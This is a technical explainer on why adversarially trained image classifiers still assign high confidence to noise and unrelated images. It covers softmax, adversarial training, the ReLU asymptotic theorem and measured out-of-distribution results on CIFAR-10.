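# Confident predictions on noise and unrelated images in adversarially trained classifiers

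## Two failures of image classifiers and how they are measured

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Researchers have studied two of its failures for more than a decade. The first is that a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can switch the classifier's answer from the right class to a wrong one. The second is that a picture belonging to none of the classes, such as the static of an untuned television, can get a label with near certainty. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed copies of its images together with their correct labels, makes the first failure much rarer. It does not reliably fix the second, and a classifier trained this way can still confidently label static a frog. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves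 Explainability*, tested a publicly released network of this kind and found that random static got higher confidence than a genuine test photograph in slightly more than half of all comparisons. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had earlier fed random noise to an ordinary network, and about half of its false positives were in the frog class.

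### Softmax confidence

For each picture, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers, the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$, one per class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier assigns logits of 2, 5 and 1 to the classes cat, frog and ship. The exponentials of these logits are about 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 158.5, gives probabilities of 4.7% for cat, 93.6% for frog and 1.7% for ship. The classifier's confidence is the largest probability, 93.6%. If the frog logit rises from 5 to 7, the confidence rises to 99.1%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many confident errors to this fast growth of the exponential, because a small increase in one logit can greatly change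 the output probabilities. Their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had an average confidence of 91% on random Gaussian noise.

Softmax cannot express "none of these", because the probabilities of the listed classes must add up to one. It also responds only to differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the example makes all three classes score badly, but the output is still 93.6% frog. The closest softmax can come to a refusal is to give every class the same probability, for a confidence of 1/K, or 10% with ten classes. Ordinary training gives the network no reason to do this, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$ for the true class $y$, and every training image has a true class on the list. This practice assumes that test images come from the same distribution as the training images, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set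 assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

### Defining the two failures

Let $x$ be a real image with true class $y$, and let ε be a small radius. The classifier fails near $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly but some perturbation δ of size at most ε gives another class the largest logit. The perturbed image $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example. Its correct class is still $y$, and the definition does not depend on the classifier's confidence.

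Now let $z$ be an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, an image from another source that belongs to none of the K classes. No label for $z$ is correct, so accuracy does not apply. The classifier fails on $z$ if its confidence is high, and the threshold for high confidence is a convention. Goodfellow and colleagues counted any class probability above 50% as an error. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) used a threshold of 95% in one of its experiments.

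The same confidence score can behave very differently in the two cases. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports tests on 14 networks. Confidence distinguished ordinary test images from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) fairly well, ranking the ordinary image higher about 89% of the time. It did far worse than chance on adversarial examples with the largest perturbation, ranking the clean image above the attacked one only about 2% of the time, because the attack had made the network very confident in the wrong class.

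The two failures can also occur together in a single input. An attacker may start from noise, or from a picture of an unrelated object, and perturb it slightly to raise the classifier's confidence. The result is an OOD adversarial example.

### The rubbish class and fooling images

Confident answers to meaningless input were an old problem by 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "rubbish class" for degenerate inputs that a person would put in none of the trained categories, and they describe the traditional remedy as an extra output for such inputs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) renewed attention to the problem in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* with pictures they called fooling images, which people cannot recognise but a network labels with high confidence.

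"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" used two existing networks, LeNet for MNIST and AlexNet for ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It generated images mainly with an evolutionary algorithm, which stores the image that the network has given the highest probability so far for each class. The algorithm mutates a randomly chosen stored image, and the mutant replaces the stored image for any class in which it gets a higher probability. One version mutated pixel values directly, starting from uniform noise. Another mutated a small program that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition.

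On MNIST, both the pixel and patterned versions soon produced unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. The pixel version needed fewer than 50 generations. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations of pixel mutation, the median confidence across classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had images at 99% or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes all pixels slightly in the direction that raises one class's probability, also produced images at 99.99% confidence.

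Nguyen and colleagues tested whether retraining could make networks harder to fool. They added a class for fooling images, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset and evolved new images to fool it. On MNIST this did not help, and evolution still produced new fooling images after 15 rounds, by which point such images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, adding 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class cut the median confidence on evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

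The difference probably lies in how the images look. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a network can tell computer-patterned images from photographs more easily than from digits, and they ran a check that supports this. They gave the retrained ImageNet network 70 patterned images that visitors to a website had bred to resemble real objects, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had evidently learned to recognise features typical of one image generator. This is a useful defence against that generator, but weak evidence that the network would reject meaningless images from other sources.

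Their leading explanation is that discriminative models, which learn only the probability of a label given an image, divide the entire input space among their classes. The region assigned to a class may be far larger than the region containing its training images. A synthetic image deep inside the assigned region can then get high confidence without resembling any training image.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

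Adversarial training grew out of work on the other failure, the changed answer near a real image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work builds on:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of labelled images and $L$ the loss. The inner part searches for the perturbation of $x$ that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small on average. The formula uses only points within ε of a labelled image.

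Two measures of the size of δ are common. An L-infinity radius limits the change to each pixel value separately. At radius 8/255, every value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move by up to 8. An L2 radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it across many. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker shift one value by half its range, or all of them by about 0.009, roughly two steps in 255. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7. The two measures therefore do not convert into each other, and a radius is hard to interpret without its norm.

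No formula gives the worst perturbation of a deep network exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues had approximated it with a single step along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y) \right)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The attack moves every value by the step size α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings back any value that has left the permitted range. With radius 8 and step size 2, a pixel whose original value is 120 must stay between 112 and 128. PGD starts it at a random value in that range, say 125. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 127, then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps for each training image, then updated the network's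 weights on the perturbed image with its original label.

They tested the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs. An ordinary network of the same design classified 95.2% of test images correctly. The adversarially trained one classified 87.3% correctly when the images were clean, 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The last figure is its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the stated radius. This figure is an upper limit because a better attack may lower it, as the drop across the three attacks suggests.

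### Test inputs

Experiments on misplaced confidence need images that certainly belong to no trained class. The simplest are uniform noise, in which each pixel value is drawn independently and every allowed value is equally likely. Shuffling the pixels of a training image also works, since it destroys the shapes but keeps the colours and brightness. Both kinds look like fine-grained static, whereas photographs contain broad areas of similar colour, so Hein and colleagues also built smoothed noise. They took equal numbers of shuffled training images and uniform noise images, blurred them all with a Gaussian filter of random width, and stretched the contrast back to the full range. The resulting images show soft blotches with no recognisable structure.

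Pictures from other datasets make a more realistic test. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the usual choices include SVHN, classroom scenes from LSUN, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes of small photographs. The test classes must not overlap with the training classes, so Hein and colleagues removed classes similar to CIFAR-10's from their ImageNet subset. Such test sets vary considerably in difficulty. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) sort the test sets for ImageNet classifiers by distance from the trained classes into "near" sets, which are close in meaning, "far" sets, and "extreme" sets such as MNIST digits. They put synthetic images in a separate category.

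Developers use noise, corrupted images and unrelated datasets for training as well as testing. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes them as the usual stand-ins for unfamiliar input when developers train a network to give such input low confidence. A low score on smoothed noise is much less impressive if the network was trained on smoothed noise, so Augustin and colleagues evaluated only on datasets they had not used in training.

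### Measures of confidence

Mean maximal confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a set of inputs. On OOD inputs, lower is better, and the minimum is 1/K. MMC is easy to read but depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling the logits in the cat, frog and ship example raises the confidence from 93.6% to 99.7% without changing any answer. Augustin and colleagues therefore divided each network's logits by a constant before comparing networks, chosen so that confidence on held-out real images matched accuracy as closely as possible.

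The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC) compares OOD inputs with real images. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) writes it as an average over random pairs, with $h$ for confidence, $x$ for an in-distribution image and $z$ for an OOD input:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[ \mathbf{1}_{h(x) > h(z)} \right]$$

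The AUC is the probability that the real image has the higher confidence, since the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one in that case and zero otherwise. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. A network can do badly on MMC and well on AUC. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Hendrycks and Gimpel had a mean confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise but an AUC of 97%, because its confidence on real photographs was even higher.

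In use, a detector rejects inputs that score below a threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) sets the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images pass. The share of out-of-distribution inputs that also pass is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, and lower is better.

MMC and AUC can move in opposite directions in terms of quality, as an invented case shows. Four real images and four noise images go through a classifier before and after some change in its training, with these confidences in per cent:

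| | Real images | Noise images | MMC on noise | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99, 97, 95, 90 | 93, 80, 70, 65 | 77% | 94% |
| After | 90, 75, 65, 50 | 78, 70, 60, 52 | 65% | 56% |

The classifier improved on MMC because its average confidence on noise fell by 12 points, but its confidence on the real images fell further. The real image had the higher confidence in 15 of the 16 possible pairings before the change and in only nine afterwards, close to the eight expected by chance. Adversarial training could plausibly cause such a shift because, as Krumpl and colleagues note, it compresses logit margins, the gaps between the largest logit and the rest. Augustin and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where one adversarially trained network had a lower MMC than the ordinary one (55.8% against 62.0%) but also a lower AUC (88.9% against 94.2%).

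*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) defines worst-case AUC as the lowest AUC attainable when an attacker may move each OOD input, within a stated radius, to the point of maximal confidence. The attacker may not discard any inputs. If one highly confident input could represent the whole set, the AUC would be near zero for almost any network, and the measure could not tell networks apart. PGD can also be used for this attack, maximizing confidence instead of the loss. Because an attack may miss the true maximum, the resulting AUC is only an upper bound on the worst-case AUC. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) calls this upper bound the adversarial AUC and pairs it with a guaranteed AUC, a lower bound derived from a mathematical bound on the confidence.

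Perturbation radii differ widely between studies. Hein and colleagues let each pixel value of a noise image change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the 8/255 used by Mądry and colleagues, while Augustin and colleagues allowed an L2 distance of 1.0 around small OOD images. Their worst-case figures therefore measure different things and cannot be ranked together.

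## Why training against small perturbations does not control distant inputs

The objective of adversarial training covers only the small balls of radius ε around labelled images. A picture outside all of these balls never enters the average. Whether the network gives it 10% confidence or 99.9%, the objective has the same value. The earlier objective of Goodfellow and colleagues has the same limit. It gives half the weight to the loss on the clean image and half to the loss one gradient-sign step away:

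$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y),\; y\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to requesting labels for new points, except that a rule replaces the human labeller and copies the label of a nearby training image. The rule works because a slightly altered image of a frog still shows a frog. Random noise has no nearby training image, so there is no suitable label to copy.

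The training data do not determine how the network classifies static. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states this more generally, saying that for any finite window of training data, infinitely many processes agree inside the window to any chosen tolerance and differ arbitrarily outside it. Two networks could have the same adversarial loss even if one labels static a frog with 99% confidence and the other gives every class 10%. Adversarial training does affect the response to static, because the same weights process photographs and noise, but the objective does not reward low confidence on static.

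### The distance from training images to noise

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. In a mid-grey image, every value is 0.5. In a uniform noise image, each value is drawn independently and uniformly from this range, so its squared difference from 0.5 averages 1/12, the variance of the uniform distribution. The squared L2 distance between the two images therefore averages 3,072/12 = 256, and the distance is about 16. Because the squared distance is a sum of so many independent terms, it varies little between noise images, and almost all of them lie between 15.6 and 16.4 from mid-grey.

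Uniform noise is closer on average to a mid-gray image than to any other fixed image, because the mean squared difference from a fixed pixel value $a$ is $1/12 + (a - 0.5)^2$, which is smallest at 0.5. For CIFAR-10, a typical noise image is at an L2 distance of about 16 from mid-gray and about 32 from an all-black image. A common L2 radius for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so noise typically lies at least 32 radii from any given training image.

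The L-infinity measure leads to the same conclusion. A noise value falls within 8/255 of a given value at most about 6% of the time, because the permitted band covers at most 16/255 of the range. A noise image is inside the ball only if all 3,072 of its values meet this condition, and the chance of that is below one in $10^{3690}$.

However, distance alone does not make a network overconfident. Unseen photographs usually lie outside the perturbation balls too, yet the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of them correctly. The calculation shows only that the training objective does not determine the network's response to noise. That response depends on how the network extrapolates beyond the training images.

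### ReLU networks far from the data

In many image classifiers, each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If every unit stays on its current side of zero, all the layers collapse into a single matrix and a single offset. The network is then an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. A network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many on-off patterns, and they divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions $Q_1, \dots, Q_R$. On each region,

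$$f(x) = V_r\, x + a_r \qquad \text{for } x \in Q_r .$$

The matrix $V_r$ has one row per class. Hein and colleagues note that this description also covers convolutional layers, skip connections, and average and max pooling.

Some of these regions extend to infinity. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes their shape to the lack of data: no training points lie out there to prompt further boundaries, so the last affine piece continues indefinitely. Hein and colleagues proved what this does to the softmax output. Suppose that no matrix $V_r$ contains two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ with

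$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1 .$$

"Almost every" means that the set of exceptions has zero volume. Increasing the factor α moves the input outwards along a ray from the origin, which for images is the all-black picture. The proof has four steps.

1. The ray ends in one region. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a ray that has left a region cannot return to it. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
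2. In that last region, call it $Q_t$, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V_t$ for that class and $a_k$ its offset. As a function of α, every logit is a straight line with slope $\langle v_k, x \rangle$.
3. One slope is the steepest. Two classes have equal slopes only if $x$ is perpendicular to the difference between their rows. Since the rows differ, such inputs form a set of zero volume.
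4. The gap between the steepest logit and every other logit therefore grows without limit. The softmax depends only on these gaps, so the confidence tends to 1.

Confidence can rise quickly as an input is scaled up. Suppose a two-class classifier receives an input that already lies in its final region, the offsets are zero, and the frog logit exceeds the ship logit by 1. The confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%. Multiplying the input by 7 adds no evidence for a frog, but it multiplies the gap by 7 and raises the confidence to $1/(1 + e^{-7})$, or 99.9%.

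The condition on the rows is weak. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless the network's output is constant. If the condition failed in one region, the result would be lost only for rays that end in that region.

The theorem still applies after adversarial training because it concerns the architecture. Training changes the values in $V_r$ and $a_r$, but the function remains affine on finitely many regions, which is all the proof uses. An adversarially trained network may have smaller slopes and need a larger α to reach the same confidence, but the theorem does not specify how large α must be. Dividing all logits by a constant likewise only increases the α required. Adding a reject class does not prevent high confidence in the other classes either, because it only adds one row to $V_r$, and a different row may have the steepest slope on many rays.

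### Radial basis function networks

Not every classifier behaves like this. A radial basis function (RBF) network builds each logit from bumps centred on the training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \beta_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

The weight $\beta_{kl}$ sets the height of a bump and γ how quickly it fades. Far from all training images, every bump has almost vanished, so all logits are close to zero and the softmax gives every class nearly 1/K. Hein and colleagues quantify the distance required. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training image, and let $B$ be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. Every class probability is within η of 1/K whenever

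$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left( \frac{B}{\log(1 + K\eta)} \right) .$$

For example, with ten classes, $B = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, every class probability is between 9% and 11% when the nearest training image is at least 11.8 away. Uniform noise is about 16 away, so its probabilities would be in this range.

Goodfellow and colleagues had observed this behaviour in an RBF network for MNIST, which never gave any class a probability above 50% on Gaussian noise. The network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial examples, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. However, RBF networks generalise poorly because each unit responds only near its centre and may not respond to the same object after a shift or a rotation. They also tried deeper networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every version that resisted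 adversarial perturbation had a high error even on its training set.

### Images in a bounded box

The ReLU theorem concerns inputs that are scaled up without limit, but pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so scaling up an image soon pushes some of them out of range. Uniform noise can barely be scaled up at all, because the largest of its 3,072 values averages 0.9997. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. On its own, it does not prove that any network is overconfident on a valid image.

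One experiment scaled each of 10,000 uniform noise images by the smallest factor α ≥ 1 that brought the network to 99.9% confidence. It then projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, setting every value above 1 to exactly 1, and counted how often the confidence still exceeded 95%. The experiment compared ordinary networks with networks trained by ACET, a method that rewards low confidence on noise and on worst-case perturbations of that noise.

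| Training data | Median α, ordinary | Median α, ACET | Above 95% after projection, ordinary | Above 95% after projection, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Scaling up the input eventually produced high confidence in every network, including the ACET networks, as the theorem predicts. The results on projected images go beyond the theorem, because these are valid images and the ordinary networks were confident about nearly all of them. But the projected images no longer look like typical static. At a scaling factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, which leaves a bright picture with scattered specks. At 45.3, about 98% do. The ordinary and ACET networks for CIFAR-10 were therefore tested on rather different images.

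On CIFAR-100, the ordinary and ACET networks both needed a median scaling factor of 9.9 to reach 99.9% confidence outside the box. After projection into the box, the ordinary network was overconfident on 99.8% of the images and the ACET network on none. Confidence far outside the box is therefore a poor guide to confidence inside it. The experiment did not include a network with standard adversarial training.

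### The linearity hypothesis

The theorem concerns only distant inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier proposed that both failures occur because networks behave too much like linear functions. Designers favour nearly linear units because they are easy to train.

Many changes too small to see can together cause a large change in the output of a unit that computes $w^\top x$. A perturbation δ changes the output by $w^\top \delta$. If no input value may move by more than ε, the output rises most when each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ weights of average size $m$, the increase is $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 8/255 and weights of size 0.05, this is about 4.8, enough to raise one of two classes from 50% to 99% probability. Moving each value up or down by ε at random would typically change the output by only about 0.09, because most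 of the changes cancel.

The same linearity can make a classifier confident on distant inputs, even when they are not carefully aligned with its weights. A linear function keeps growing in the direction of its weights, so its outputs are more extreme far from the data than near it. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, generating a point far from the data is enough to find a confident false positive, and a larger norm brings more confidence.

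Several experiments in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" support this view. On Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, a deep MNIST network assigned some class a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8% on these errors. A softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, made the same error in 59.8% of cases, so the error does not require depth. In another experiment, the ten logits of one digit image changed almost linearly as the image was moved along the gradient-sign direction. A short move produced an adversarial example, and a longer move in the same direction produced meaningless input with an even more extreme prediction.

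Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a softmax regression and the RBF network on adversarial examples made for the deep network. When the softmax regression also misclassified an example, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with only 54.3% when the RBF network also misclassified one. The deep network's mistakes thus resembled those of a linear model, although Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity does not explain all of them.

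The linearity hypothesis explains why an ordinary network fails on both small perturbations and distant noise, but it is much less informative about a network after adversarial training. Unlike a linear function, a deep network can be constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs, and adversarial training pushes it toward this. In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, such training cut the error on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. If the network has become flat inside the perturbation balls, the linear argument no longer holds there. But the slopes may have shrunk everywhere or only near photographs, so it is unclear how the network will respond to static 16 units away.

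Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until its error rate on Gaussian noise was zero, without reducing its accuracy on clean digits. A single gradient-sign step from a noise image could still fool it. Low confidence at one point does not guarantee low confidence nearby, so even if errors on noise and errors on perturbed images share a cause, the same remedy may not fix both.

### Later theory on distant inputs

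Later work has looked for changes to the network that remove the limit of 100%. One is to replace fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights and average the predictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse the two-class case with a Gaussian distribution. If φ is the vector of features entering the last layer, and that layer's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the averaged prediction is approximately a logistic function of

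$$z = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}} .$$

Far from the data, the numerator and denominator of $z$ both grow in proportion to the distance, so $z$ approaches a finite value and the confidence stays below 100%. A distribution over the last layer's weights alone is enough to keep it there. The limit can still be high. For a single feature whose weight has mean 2, the confidence tends to 96% if the standard deviation is 1 and to 69% if it is 4. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that the limit need not be the uniform prediction, and proposes an extension to correct this.

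*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) obtains the uniform limit differently, by combining the classifier with a second network that estimates the probability that an input belongs to the training distribution. The last layer of this second network has only negative weights, and its input features are never negative. As the features grow, this probability falls towards zero, and the combined output tends to 1/K for every class.

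A third approach adds an extra class for unfamiliar input. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) introduces PreLoad, which computes that class's logit from the squares of the features, with positive weights. Far from the training data, this logit outgrows the ordinary ones, which increase only in proportion to the features. PreLoad was tested on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six sets of valid images, including unscaled noise. The comparison included outlier exposure, which trains for uniform output on unrelated images, and DDU, which fits a density model to the features of an ordinary network. The table gives each CIFAR-10 network's false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate.

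| Method | Noise × 10,000 | Six sets of valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| DDU | 0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

DDU rejected all of the scaled noise, on which outlier exposure failed completely, but outlier exposure did far better than DDU on valid images. A guarantee about behavior at infinity is therefore little evidence of how a classifier will handle images it could receive, such as static, house numbers and classrooms.

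The theorem does not apply to some common architectures, such as those with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer to a fixed mean and spread for each input. Rashid and colleagues observe that the logits after such a layer remain bounded, so the confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 100%. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits in this way, because it takes its scale from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a squared-error loss. Without layer normalisation, the expected output of these networks grows without bound for some training sets, but a single normalised layer keeps it bounded for every training set. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence, since a gap of 7 between two classes gives 99.9%.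 Ziomek and colleagues also stress that stable extrapolation need not be correct.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against a general rule of overconfidence. Across eight datasets, predictions usually moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. For a classifier, this constant is close to the training label frequencies, which are 10% per class on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the effect to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to a few directions in feature space. Unfamiliar inputs have smaller components in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the constant offsets determine the output.

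This does not contradict the ReLU theorem. Kang and colleagues studied inputs of ordinary size, whereas the theorem lets the size grow without limit. A noise image with a logit gap of 0.1 gets almost even odds between two classes, but in the zero-offset example, multiplying the image by 70 would raise the confidence to 99.9%. Also, most of their test images were altered images of the trained classes, such as sketches or noisy photographs of cars, rather than pictures of something else.

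Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial examples for an MNIST classifier produced larger internal signals than clean digits and moved the predictions away from the constant. The same happened when they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, to portraits given to a network that estimates age. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same portraits moved the predictions towards the constant. How a network responds to meaningless texture may therefore depend on which features it has learned to use, and neither the distance from the training images nor the behaviour at infinity determines that.

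## Confidence on unmodified noise and unrelated datasets

Neither the training objective nor the theory of distant inputs determines how an adversarially trained network responds to noise, so its response has to be measured. Augustin and colleagues published the most detailed measurements in 2020, in the appendix to a paper proposing a new training method. Part of that appendix covers noise and unrelated photographs that no attacker has altered.

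### Networks, test sets and rescaling

Augustin and colleagues trained an ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones on each of four datasets. These were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "frog". The L2 radii for adversarial training were 0.25 and 0.5 for the small images, and 1.75 and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet, whose images are 224 pixels wide. All were residual networks, with 18 layers for SVHN and 50 for the other datasets. For CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, the comparison also included a pretrained network from Mądry's laboratory, trained at the larger radius.

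Each CIFAR-10 network was tested on six sets of outliers: SVHN, CIFAR-100, LSUN classrooms, the ImageNet subset, uniform noise and smoothed noise. None of the networks was trained on outliers.

To make the networks' confidences comparable, Augustin and colleagues divided the logits by 1.61 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 1.20 for the Mądry-lab network, and 1.11 and 1.39 for their own adversarially trained networks at radius 0.5 and 0.25. The correction therefore lowers the ordinary network's confidence most. With a logit gap of 3 between two classes, dividing by 1.61 lowers the confidence from 95.3% to 86.6%, while dividing by 1.11 lowers it only to 93.7%. Without this correction, the ordinary network's MMC would compare less well with the others than it does in the table below. The AUC hardly changes because rescaling barely alters the order of the confidences.

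### Results on CIFAR-10

All figures are percentages, and every row except the last gives the AUC.

| Outliers | Ordinary | Mądry lab, radius 0.5 | AT, radius 0.5 | AT, radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 95.0 | 46.1 | 83.2 | 94.6 |
| Smoothed noise | 94.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| SVHN | 96.8 | 91.9 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.6 | 84.3 | 85.3 | 89.1 |
| LSUN classrooms | 95.6 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 92.5 |
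| ImageNet subset | 91.6 | 84.8 | 85.9 | 89.0 |
| Average AUC | 94.2 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 92.7 |
| MMC, all six sets | 62.0 | 62.7 | 55.8 | 55.2 |

The Mądry-lab network's AUC of 46.1% on uniform noise is by far the worst score. The paper does not list the network's confidence on this noise. After rescaling, its average confidence on test photographs was within 2.6 points of its 90.8% accuracy, and the noise received higher confidence than those photographs slightly more often than not, so its confidence on the noise was probably roughly 90% or more. Without uniform noise, the network's average AUC would be 88.9%, about 5 points below the ordinary network instead of 12.

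All four networks did well on smoothed noise, scoring between 93.7% and 95.5%, and two of the three adversarially trained networks did slightly better than the ordinary one. Results on one kind of noise therefore can't be used to predict results on the other.

The differences are smaller on photographs, but more consistent. Every adversarially trained network scored 1.5 to 7.3 points below the ordinary one on all four datasets. CIFAR-100 was among the hardest, presumably because its pictures look most like the training images.

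*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reports consistent results from a separate measurement of an adversarially robust CIFAR-10 network with 87.4% accuracy. The network's AUC was 82.7% on CIFAR-100, 90.0% on SVHN and 94.5% on smoothed noise, compared with 90.0%, 93.9% and 96.7% for an ordinary network in the same paper. The drop in AUC was again largest on CIFAR-100 and smallest on smoothed noise.

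In absolute terms, adversarial training did not make these networks much more confident about outliers. The Mądry-lab network's MMC was 0.7 points higher than the ordinary network's, and the MMCs of the other two were more than 6 points lower. But 55% is still far above the ideal of 10%, and adversarial training mostly worsened the separation between outliers and real images.

Adversarial training at radius 0.5 lowered the AUC by about 5 points, although the average gap in confidence between real images and outliers barely changed. Since rescaling brings average confidence on real images close to accuracy, subtracting the MMC from the accuracy gives an estimate of this gap. It is about 34 points for the ordinary network (96.2 minus 62.0) and 35 for the adversarially trained one (90.8 minus 55.8). The AUC probably fell because adversarial training widens the spread of confidence, leaving more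 real photographs with middling confidence, where they mix with the outliers.

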